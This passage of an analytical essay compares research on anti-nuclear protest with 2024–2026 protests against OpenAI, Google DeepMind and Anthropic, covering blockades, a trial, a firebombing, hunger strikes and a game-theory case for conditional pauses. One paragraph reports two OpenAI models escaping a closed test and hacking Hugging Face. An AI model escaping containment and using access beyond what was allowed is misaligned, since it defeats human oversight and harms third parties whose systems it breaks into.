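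Companies can also exploit the differences between groups, as PG&E did in California. In 1958 the utility announced a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco. A coalition that included ranchers, students, musicians and a marine biologist fought the plan until PG&E withdrew it in 1964. Piazza and Perretti recount that the company then gave up another scenic site, at Nipomo Dunes, because it feared the same result. In return, the Sierra Club, a large conservation group, agreed to support a plant at Diablo Canyon. PG&E had made this deal with the moderates long before the Abalone Alliance blockaded Diablo Canyon.

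### What state commissions did to profits

*Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain* (Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza, 2021) found that state commissions let utilities earn a lower return on assets after anti-nuclear protests.

Suppose a commission lets a utility with $1 billion in assets earn 12% a year, or $120 million. If the commission lowers the return to 11.5% after a series of protests, the company loses $5 million a year until the next decision. These figures are invented, but they show how a small cut in the return could cost a utility many times what LILCO spent on security for the mass protest at Shoreham, even if no protester went near its plant.

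The protesters wanted to stop reactors and had not asked for lower returns, but Fremeth and colleagues offer several reasons why a commission might respond by lowering them. Protests make officials look at a company more closely, so they are more likely to find that it has broken a rule. Officials may also judge the company more harshly in general, especially if its reputation was already poor. And they may tighten the rules on some other matter to show that they are protecting the public.

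The effect was stronger where elected politicians shared the protesters' aims and regulators were sympathetic. This helps explain why similar marches could achieve more in one state than another. New York's governor and legislature came to oppose Shoreham, while New Hampshire's governor in 1977 supported Seabrook. Protest seems to have given officials a reason, or an excuse, to act as they were already inclined to.

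When bills rise quickly, residents get angry with their utility and commissioners become less generous, so returns might have fallen in the same states without any protests. The strength of the result therefore depends on how well the study separated the effect of protest from that of public anger about prices. The result is also about the company's income, not whether its reactors were finished. A utility with less income may cancel a plant, or it may hurry to finish the plant so that it can start charging for it, as Seabrook's owner tried to do.

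### What happens after a win or a defeat

The studies described so far treated protest as the cause and the company's decision as the effect. Piazza and Perretti instead examined how a company's decision affected protest. They followed 2,025 American counties, all within 100 miles of a proposed reactor, from 1960 to 1995.

Each reactor cancelled within 100 miles of a county was associated with a 27% rise in anti-nuclear protest there. Each completed reactor was associated with a 14% fall in anti-nuclear protest and a 2.3% rise in protests about other issues, especially nuclear weapons. Piazza and Perretti conclude that success encourages activists to continue, while defeated activists become discouraged or move to another cause.

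They illustrate this with Montague, Massachusetts, where Northeast Utilities planned a nuclear plant in the early 1970s. In 1974 a local farmer, Sam Lovejoy, sabotaged the project's weather tower with farm tools and turned himself in to the police with a four-page statement. The company postponed the plant in 1975 and later dropped it. Lovejoy and other opponents helped to found the Clamshell Alliance and took their campaign to Seabrook.

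Protests were rare, with at most 341 in about 58,700 county-years, or one for every 170, so even a 27% rise meant few extra protests in any one county. Another difficulty is that cancellations and protests were both most common around 1980. Piazza and Perretti's main model allowed for national trends but would not run with a separate adjustment for each year. A simpler model with that adjustment showed the same pattern.

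If the finding is right, a company with more than one project has to include later protests in the concession cost. A utility that cancelled one of three unfinished reactors would face more determined opposition to the other two. Similarly, an AI company that agreed to delay one model would have to consider whether protesters would return for the next. PG&E addressed this problem in its Nipomo Dunes deal by obtaining support for its next plant in exchange for its concession.

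### Missing protests and chosen targets

These researchers all relied on the New York Times, so their studies miss the protests it didn't cover and do not fully confirm one another. The Times was still the best single source available. King and Soule checked six years of the Wall Street Journal and found that it had reported only 6% of the protests against companies that the Times had covered.

Piazza and Perretti compared the Times with about 1,400 local newspapers. The number of local articles about nuclear protest closely tracked the number of protests reported in the Times, with a correlation of 0.93. This shows that the Times coverage matched the timing of the movement, but it could still have missed small protests, such as a picket of 15 people outside a utility's office in Alabama. The archive contains few protests in the South and the Midwest, where utilities proposed many reactors.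 People there may have protested less, or reporters in New York may have heard about it less. If small protests did occur near reactors that the researchers counted as untouched by protest, the comparison between the two groups is less clear than it looks.

Protesters also choose their targets, and a campaign against a company that is already failing will look effective even if it has no effect. King and Soule compared the companies in their study with others in the same industries and found that protesters tended to pick large companies with weak cash flow, and companies that had faced protests before. They then applied a statistical correction for this choice, and their results barely changed. Piazza and Wang did the same for reactors. The correction is meant to account even for differences that researchers cannot measure, but it works only if its assumptions about those differences hold.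 This matters for reactors because local opponents often knew things that no data set contains, such as how badly the work was going or whether the utility's partners wanted to leave, and they could have concentrated on the projects they thought they could stop.

Randomly assigning protests to reactors would solve this problem, but nobody can do that. The next best evidence would come from a protest prevented by chance, such as a march called off because of a storm, so that researchers could compare otherwise similar plants. None of these studies had such evidence.

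### Direct or indirect?

Piazza and Perretti's study of 214 reactors is the best test of direct pressure on companies, because it excluded cases in which a state or a court had made the decision. When utilities made the decision themselves, more protest did not lead to more cancellations. Piazza and Wang excluded only research reactors and those in overseas territories, so their sample of 241 reactors still included cancellations by states and courts. In that sample, protest was associated with cancellation.

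One would expect that difference if protests worked mainly through governments and judges. It is only a hint, because the two studies also covered different years and counted protests differently, one by state and the other by distance. But it is consistent with what happened at Shoreham, where the plant's opponents won once the state sided with them.

The study of utilities' returns gives clearer evidence that protesters can affect companies through regulators. Regulators acted in ways that hurt the companies, and did so more where they already sympathised with the protesters. No commission sets AI developers' profits, so protesters against them would need another official with power over the company's income or permits.

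King and Soule's work supports the idea that protests can put pressure on a company through its investors, but it shows an effect only on the share price. An average loss of 0.4% to 1% is unlikely to persuade managers to abandon their main product. Such a loss matters more to a company that must soon sell new shares than to one like Anthropic, whose outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

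Piazza and Perretti found that utilities were less likely to give up a reactor if much of their business was already nuclear, even though they could burn coal instead. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to sway an AI company by direct pressure, because OpenAI and Anthropic have little business besides AI. Google has other businesses, so if AI companies behave like utilities, it should be the easiest of the three to persuade.

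## Blocking the doors at OpenAI

Stop AI, the group that blockaded OpenAI, grew out of a dispute over whether to break the law. Its co-founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both belonged to PauseAI, a movement that began in Utrecht in 2023 and wants to halt the most advanced AI by lawful means. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, expelled them for advocating civil disobedience. A similar dispute, over cutting fences, had split the Clamshell Alliance after its largest protests, whereas the split in PauseAI came before the first blockade.

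Kirchner and Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024 to demand a permanent, international ban on developing AI. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest* describes the group as mostly a few people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. One member, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. Kaufmyn saw a credible risk that AI would wipe out humanity within one to three years, and asked what others would do if they believed the same.

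### Chains on a Saturday

In October 2024 an organiser announced the first sit-in at OpenAI's gate in a post called *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. The post contains the group's boldest claim, that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. But the organiser personally thought that a few people at the gate could be a nuisance to OpenAI and attract public attention, while stopping AI would take many communities acting together.

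Members blocked OpenAI's doors several times between then and February 2025, and some were already facing charges when they came back. On 22 February 2025 Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door's handles, and the protesters sat down in front. According to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, they wanted OpenAI shut down and a permanent government ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people).

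The protest took place on a Saturday, when the office was closed. OpenAI called 911. Police told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The protesters refused, and officers arrested three of them and cut the chain.

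A judge later barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises. He announced on social media that he would keep protesting there, and when he went back on 4 December 2025, police took him to jail. He was still being held without bond the next day. An order like this takes a court very little effort and can remove a large part of a group this small. New Hampshire, by contrast, had to house more than 500 Seabrook protesters for nearly two weeks.

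### What a blocked office costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2,000 people work in an AI company's office and that each costs the company $1,000 a day. A crowd blocks the only entrance for two hours of an eight-hour day. If everyone waited outside, the company would lose a quarter of a day's work, or $500,000. If four out of five worked somewhere else, it would lose $100,000. On a Saturday, it would only have to pay someone to cut the lock. In all three cases, the computers that train the company's models would keep running in data centres elsewhere.

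Blocking a reactor construction site does more damage than blocking an office, because office staff can work from home or catch up later, while each day lost on a reactor's critical work delays its opening. The utility at Wyhl put the cost of delay at about 200,000 marks a day. A utility that owed $1 billion at 12% would pay about $330,000 a day in interest.

That comparison slightly overstates what the nuclear protesters achieved, since most of them never stopped work at a site for long, and the Shoreham occupation was on a weekend. But they at least protested in the right place, at the sites themselves. Stop AI's organiser had named data centres as targets too, but the blockades that led to the arrests were at office doors.

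In Luders's terms, Stop AI imposed a disruption cost close to zero on OpenAI, but its demand that the company cease to exist carried the highest possible concession cost. Luders's theory predicts that a company in that position will resist. OpenAI left the matter to the police and did not respond to KQED's requests for comment.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn admitted blocking the doors. They wanted a trial because it would publicise their cause. Stop AI said it would be the first time in history that a jury of ordinary people was asked about the threat of human extinction.

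To put that question to a jury, they needed the necessity defence. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) explains that it excuses an illegal act done to prevent a more serious harm. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue it. The defence wanted evidence from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us". In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Altman's lawyers fought it, and the court threw it out in December. Kaufmyn still hoped to issue another.

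Even a juror who accepted the defence's claims about extinction could ask how chaining the doors of a closed office on a Saturday would have prevented it. Courts usually also consider whether the defendant had a lawful alternative, and PauseAI was pursuing several.

Kirchner had failed to appear at a hearing in November 2025, and Kaufmyn became the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. The jury heard from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley who has long warned about the technology. In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse.

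It is unclear from the district attorney's announcement and Gazetteer SF's coverage whether the judge let jurors consider the necessity defence. If so, the twelve jurors heard an expert on the danger and were not persuaded that it excused the blockade. Otherwise, the verdict is not evidence of what they thought of AI. Kaufmyn said that the result "made me disappointed in humans".

After the verdict, the judge, Michael Begert, dismissed the charge of interfering with a business, which Mishaan attributed to "first amendment issues". Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, and would serve seven with credit for good time, beginning on 14 August. Kaufmyn also received fines and fees, which 128 hours of community service would cover, and an order to stay 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.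 The maximum jail sentence was a year, and Kaufmyn had guessed 30 days.

The trial brought the group little publicity. About 20 members held a press conference on the steps of City Hall before it began, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to the group's press release. The subpoena, by contrast, had made national headlines, probably because people don't expect to see a chief executive served with court papers during a public talk.

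By the time of the sentencing, Stop AI was turning to the city's legislators. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," said Kaufmyn, who named Rafael Mandelman, president of the board of supervisors and an old acquaintance, as the person to win over. This was a large change for a group that had set out to stop AI by blocking company offices. Mandelman was also an odd choice, because a city board has far less power over OpenAI than New York State had over Shoreham's owner. Others kept to the old method, and in November 2026 Pho saw a co-founder of the group in handcuffs outside Anthropic.

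### Threats and a firebomb

On 21 November 2025, the day Kirchner missed the court hearing, callers told San Francisco police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". OpenAI told employees to shelter in place. According to a Wired report reposted as *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the company also told them to take off their badges when they left the building and avoid clothes with its logo, though a senior member of its security team saw no sign of an active threat. The next day, Stop AI announced that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon. Kirchner said he had left the group. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

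In an FBI affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's home at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. No injuries were reported at the house. Villalobos also alleges that at about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document that warned of human extinction and listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors.

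Two days later, police arrested two more people after a gun was fired near Altman's property. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, noted that it was unclear whether the shooting was related to Altman, so it should not count as an attack on the company without further evidence.

Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges and eight state ones, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. In July, his lawyer told the press that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). District Attorney Brooke Jenkins had earlier said there was no evidence of mental illness and described him as someone who believed he had a mission. A judge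 set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

### How the peaceful groups responded

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member, though he had posted on their online forums. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over two years on its public chat server and said none explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Stop AI also announced that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, although Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated with the group when Kaufmyn's trial began.

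Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that repeated warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such groups for violence merely because they exist. Lubrano also warned that ignoring people's concerns can drive some of them to extremes, as happened with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century.

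Both could be right. Someone who sincerely expects everyone to die soon may conclude that almost anything is justified, and a peaceful group may still be the best place for that person. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". In the exchange on Stop AI's forum, a ban on violent talk protected the group's reputation, but the man went quiet and the members lost any chance to argue with him.

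The attack immediately disrupted PauseAI's work. Elmore had flown to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but on landing had to answer questions about a firebombing instead. Sizemore said some members of Stop AI had become anxious about being associated with it.

It is harder to tell whether the groups lost public support. Nolan cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one, and a Gallup poll in which the share of young people who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year. But NBC polled in March and Gallup published its results in the week of the attack, so neither poll can show the attack's effect. Both also measured opinions of AI, and many people who dislike AI may dislike the protesters too. Measuring a radical flank effect would require asking the same questions about the peaceful groups before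 and after 10 April, and no such survey has been found.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the damage was limited. Six months later, Irreplaceable, a new nonprofit, organised a national walkout against AI with established partners, including National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, but not PauseAI or Stop AI. Their absence may reflect caution, but the list includes Evitable, an AI safety nonprofit that Sizemore called loosely affiliated with Stop AI.

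### Who got an answer from OpenAI

By 2026 other groups were protesting against OpenAI for other reasons. In March protesters rallied against its contract with the Pentagon, which had also set off a campaign to boycott the company's chatbots (Local News Matters, 2026). On 10 August more than 30 students occupied its Washington lobbying office straight after a training session on how to organise their campuses against technology companies, according to Common Dreams.

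Later that week, people dressed as rogue AI agents protested at OpenAI in Bellevue, Washington, as part of a month of actions in more than 20 states. They were mocking an incident in July. According to GeekWire's *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test, carried out some 17,600 hacking actions over four days and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The New York Post called the protest "cringeworthy", but GeekWire considered any national coverage a win.

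Officials were pressing OpenAI about the same incident. On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote that the company might have broken state and federal law, and asked it to preserve its records. On 10 August, the day of the students' sit-in, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other members of Congress demanded more information (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied to them on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs, though it did reveal significant security errors.

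OpenAI received a letter from Congress on the day of the sit-in, which ended in arrests. The company answered the letter within three weeks. The protests are unlikely to have prompted it, since the attorneys general had already written six days before the students arrived. The letter was about the hacking involving OpenAI's own models, which gave officials a better reason to question the company than any blockade had. Senator Bernie Sanders, who urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause that summer, also cited recent incidents and the danger of misuse, according to Human Rights Research's *AI Safety Protester Jailed*.

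### A walkout addressed to Congress

Irreplaceable drew the same conclusion about who held power. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the group in August 2026 with the stated goal of turning anger about AI into federal legislation. During its 50-city walkout on 20 October, about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco office with signs that read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", according to KQED.

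The rally's two dozen people were about as many as Stop AI could bring to City Hall, and far fewer than the average of 90 in King and Soule's study of protests at companies. But the rally didn't need a large crowd at OpenAI's office, because nobody tried to keep staff out and the protesters wanted a freeze that only Congress could impose on the whole industry. The other rallies probably mattered more, because a member of Congress two weeks from an election has reason to notice a crowd in their own district.

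Some members of Congress already agreed that it should act. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, a month before the walkout, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. The House recessed early anyway, and *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that it would not return until after the elections on 3 November. The House was therefore not sitting when Irreplaceable's supporters appealed to it. News coverage up to early December 2026 records no reply to them from OpenAI and no vote in Congress on a freeze.

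## Hunger strikes and marches at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In June 2025, PauseAI's British branch protested at the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The group was protesting because Google had released a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the safety information it had promised to publish. This was a far smaller complaint than the one Stop AI had brought to OpenAI.

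### A late safety report

Google had made the promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (February in some news reports), when it and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement with no penalties. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain whether outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* reports that Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 but published nothing about its safety tests. On 3 April the head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental", so the report on the tests would come later. On 9 April Google avoided a direct question from Fortune about whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had examined the model.

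On 16 April, 22 days after the model's release by TIME's count, Google published a model card, the document in which it reports such tests. TIME found only a brief section on safety. A longer version published on 28 April described significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

PauseAI scheduled its protest for 30 June and expected more than 100 people, which would make it the group's largest so far. The organiser, Ella Hughes, said in the Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that Google needed a reminder that people were paying attention "even if the politicians are letting things slide".

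By then Google had published most of what it would publish. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) dates one more technical report to late June, but Google had said in May that it was coming. The protesters can't take credit for any of these documents, which still lacked the names of the outside testers and an answer about the government institute.

They got both two months later by other means. PauseAI's volunteers had been emailing their representatives, and on 29 August the group released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, signed by 60 parliamentarians (now 63). PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asked DeepMind to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who had tested each model and when.

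A spokesperson replied that Google was keeping its commitments. The company also told TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, and it named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. However, the institute had received the model only after its release.

In August, Google answered a question it had avoided in April, most likely because a magazine was about to print an accusation from 60 legislators, including a former defence secretary. PauseAI had organised this indirect pressure through politicians and the press. The gain was small. Google had met part of one demand, for one model, in an email to a journalist, and had promised nothing about the next release.

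Luders's theory would lead us to expect more, because the demand was easy to meet. Google could have met it in March by finishing its paperwork sooner or releasing the model about three weeks later. But Google also had little to lose by refusing, and a company in that position tends to do what its competitors do. OpenAI had published the safety report for one of its products 22 days late that year, and Elon Musk's company xAI had published none for its model Grok 4. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had singled out Google because it was nearby. Miller concluded that voluntary commitments didn't work and that Britain needed "real regulation".

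Many of the signatories sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI. They could embarrass Google, but unlike New York's officials at Shoreham, they had no power over its income.

### Two fasts in September

Within days of the letter, two men began hunger strikes outside AI companies. Guido Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder who had chained OpenAI's doors that February, sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi then began a fast outside DeepMind in London, saying he was there to support Reichstadter.

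Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing the technology. Trazzi appealed to everyone at DeepMind, from directors to junior staff, to do what they could to end the race between the companies. He specifically asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

Accounts differ on how long the London fast lasted. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, for which Trazzi was interviewed, gives its length as a week. The news site Trending Topics reported that the strike at DeepMind lasted 18 days. Landes, in *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind*, wrote that Trazzi and Reichstadter were entering a second week on water alone. A third man, Denys Sheremet, had joined Trazzi, so the 18 days may cover the whole strike and the week only Trazzi's part in it. Reichstadter fasted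 for about a month.

Trazzi told Transformer that he was inspired by Gandhi's fasts and frustrated by a short PauseAI protest he had attended, which he found too easy to ignore. He said you put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". A man sitting on the pavement barely disrupts an AI company's work, but if a hunger striker collapses, people may blame whoever could have ended the strike by agreeing to the demand.

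That threat depends on many people watching. Gandhi was the best-known man in India, and the British government had to consider the unrest that might follow his death. Few people knew of Reichstadter or Trazzi. Both companies kept working on their next models during the fasts, and neither Hassabis nor Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appears to have answered the two men in public while they fasted.

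### What Hassabis said at Davos

Campaigners have since cited Hassabis as a supporter of a pause, based on an interview in January 2026 during the World Economic Forum at Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He said, "I think so." He added that he had long hoped the world's scientists would work through the last steps together as human-level AI came close, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments share.

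This was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but Trazzi's condition was only that the other major companies agree. Chang's question added every country, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Hassabis was also giving a personal opinion about a hypothetical case, and he did not say that DeepMind would stop.

The idea of a joint halt was already familiar before the hunger strikes, though the strikes may have helped spread it. In 2023 more than 1,100 technology experts had signed a letter asking for a six-month stop to training, and Hassabis had hoped for a shared laboratory before the strikes began. His statement that he would stop if everyone else in the world did also committed him to very little.

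### Why a company might promise to stop if others do

The demand for a conditional pause is meant to address the main reason AI companies give for refusing to stop, which is that their rivals would carry on. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each can race or pause. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome looks to each company's managers, where higher is better.

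| | B races | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| A pauses | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Both companies would rather pause together (3 each) than race together (2 each), because their managers think the race is dangerous. But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Protesters outside A's office who ask it to stop alone are asking it to go from 2 to 0.

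Now replace "pause" with a promise to pause if the other company does.

| | B races | B promises to pause if A does |
|---|---|---|
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| A promises to pause if B does | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A company loses nothing, at least on paper, by promising to stop if its rival makes the same promise, and it may gain. Both companies stop if both promise, and the race goes on as before if only one does. This is a clever demand for protesters to make because it takes away the excuse that a company cannot stop alone. An executive who has warned that AI might kill everyone would find it awkward to refuse.

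The promise only works if the managers prefer a joint pause. If they would score it at 1 because of the revenue they would lose, they have no reason to promise, or they will promise and hope that somebody else refuses. The payoffs in the second table also hold only if each company can see what the other is doing. If A makes the promise but secretly goes on training, it gets 4 if nobody notices. If inspectors catch it in time, B resumes training and both are back at 2. When inspectors catch half of all cheats, cheating is worth an average of 3, the same as honesty. If they catch fewer than half, cheating is worth more. Much of the work that leads to a stronger model happens on computers that also serve customers, so the inspectors would need access to the data centres.

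Someone also has to enforce the agreement. A chief executive's statement is not a contract, and competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so the companies would probably need a government's permission even to do what they promised. Trazzi has suggested that enforcement could follow once everyone had agreed, but a company will be reluctant to agree before it knows who will check that the others comply.

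Agreement is even harder with more companies. If six companies must all join, and each independently has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all six do is about 53%. If one refuses, the other five promises have no effect. Some of the developers are in China, where protests in London or San Francisco can't put pressure on them. On a panel with Hassabis at Davos, Amodei said the two of them could probably work something out if the race were only between their companies, but he thought an enforceable agreement with rival countries would be very hard to reach.

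### Anthropic withdraws its own promise

For more than two years, Anthropic promised to pause the training of stronger models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures had fallen behind what the models could do, whether or not its rivals did the same. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic's explanation, which is close to the first table above, is that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay a dangerous model in some cases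 where it had a significant lead.

The company also promised regular public reports on risk, so the new version wasn't a retreat on every point. But it is evidence against the idea that companies can be shamed into a halt. Anthropic had already promised to pause, and had been praised for it, but decided that it could not keep the promise while its competitors carried on. It had made the commitment in 2023 without being forced to by protest, and protest did not stop it from dropping the commitment in 2026.

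On Saturday 21 March, about a month later, dozens of people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters. They then went to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, and wanted each chief executive to commit publicly to a conditional pause (Campbell 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Trazzi was now speaking for a group called Stop the AI Race. Visiting all three companies in one afternoon suited the demand, which no single company could meet.

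The White House had just released a plan for national AI legislation that would limit the companies' liability, and Campbell gave that plan as much space in his report as the march. Two of the people he quoted, a technology expert and a state senator, talked only about what governments should do. Reporters may turn a protest aimed at a company into a story about Washington, though that may not be bad for the protesters.

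The next march, on Saturday 11 July, was bigger. Hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). Two of their banners read "STOP THE AI RACE" and "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE". Both marches were on a weekend, when more people are free to come but fewer employees are there to see them. None of the companies had made the promise by early December, although their heads had begun to call for a slowdown.

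### Withdrawn within days

Between the two marches, the federal government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which no protest had done. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on 12 June. The company could not offer the two models again until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

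Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order, according to Fortune (2026). David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told the magazine that anyone betting on such companies should have expected the government to intervene.

The government's use of export controls is the best clue to its reasons. These controls are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners, and anyone abroad with an internet connection can use a model that a company offers to the public. In April Anthropic had itself restricted an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, because its hacking ability had improved so sharply. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model really was much better at exploiting software flaws. Officials most likely feared that foreign users would use the new models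 for hacking.

The administration may also have had a less respectable motive, as it had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months over the military's use of Claude. On the Monday after the order, the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models. It is hard to know how much the quarrel influenced the order. Neither explanation involves the March protesters.

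The order also fell well short of what the protesters wanted. It took two models away from customers for 19 days, but Anthropic could keep training its next models. Still, it shows how quickly the company's position can change when an official with the power to act uses it. Congress has never created a licensing agency for AI like the one that delayed Seabrook and Diablo Canyon, but the Commerce Department withheld permission without one. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

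### What investors read, and the crowd on Howard Street

Anthropic had to tell investors about such dangers before it could sell them shares. Gizmodo reported in August 2026 that the company expected to be frank about the public backlash against AI, which would have been unusual. When SpaceX, which sells the chatbot Grok, went public earlier that year, it warned that Grok might offend users or advertisers but apparently didn't mention people who object to AI as such.

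The list of risks in the prospectus that Anthropic published in October is 69,800 words long, about four and a half times the length of Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The list includes catastrophe for humanity, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that it also includes damage to Amodei's reputation. If the company depends that much on his reputation, protesters who embarrass him might have some direct influence over it. But lawyers list every danger they can think of, because investors can sue over one that the company left out, so a warning is poor evidence of what its managers worry about.

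In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, explains that the company expects this because of its views on AI safety. Politicians might punish Anthropic for being too worried about AI, while the protesters outside thought it was not nearly worried enough. After June, the political risk was easy to believe in because the government had already shown that it could take the company's products off the market.

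Reichstadter, who had fasted outside Anthropic 14 months earlier, was one of four people arrested at the company's door on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Pho reports that police formed a wall in front of the entrance after the arrests, while members of Stop AI kept walking around the building with their signs. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, was among the speakers.

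The protesters had different complaints. KQED heard some worry about a financial bubble, and others about laboratories that use models they can't control to do their research. Many wanted to ban recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic writes on its own website is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company and the protesters were closer on the facts than a blocked doorway suggests, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic should be the one to continue.

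The protesters at the Nasdaq building in New York were from the group Stop Funding Billionaires. They thought the share sale was unfair to pension savers because early investors could sell their shares sooner than index funds, which buy whatever is in the index. Police quickly arrested at least four of them, according to Wilkins. Trading went ahead, as it had during the attempt to close the stock exchange in 1979. The share sale was the largest ever, so the protest had not deterred many buyers.

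### Should they protest at companies at all?

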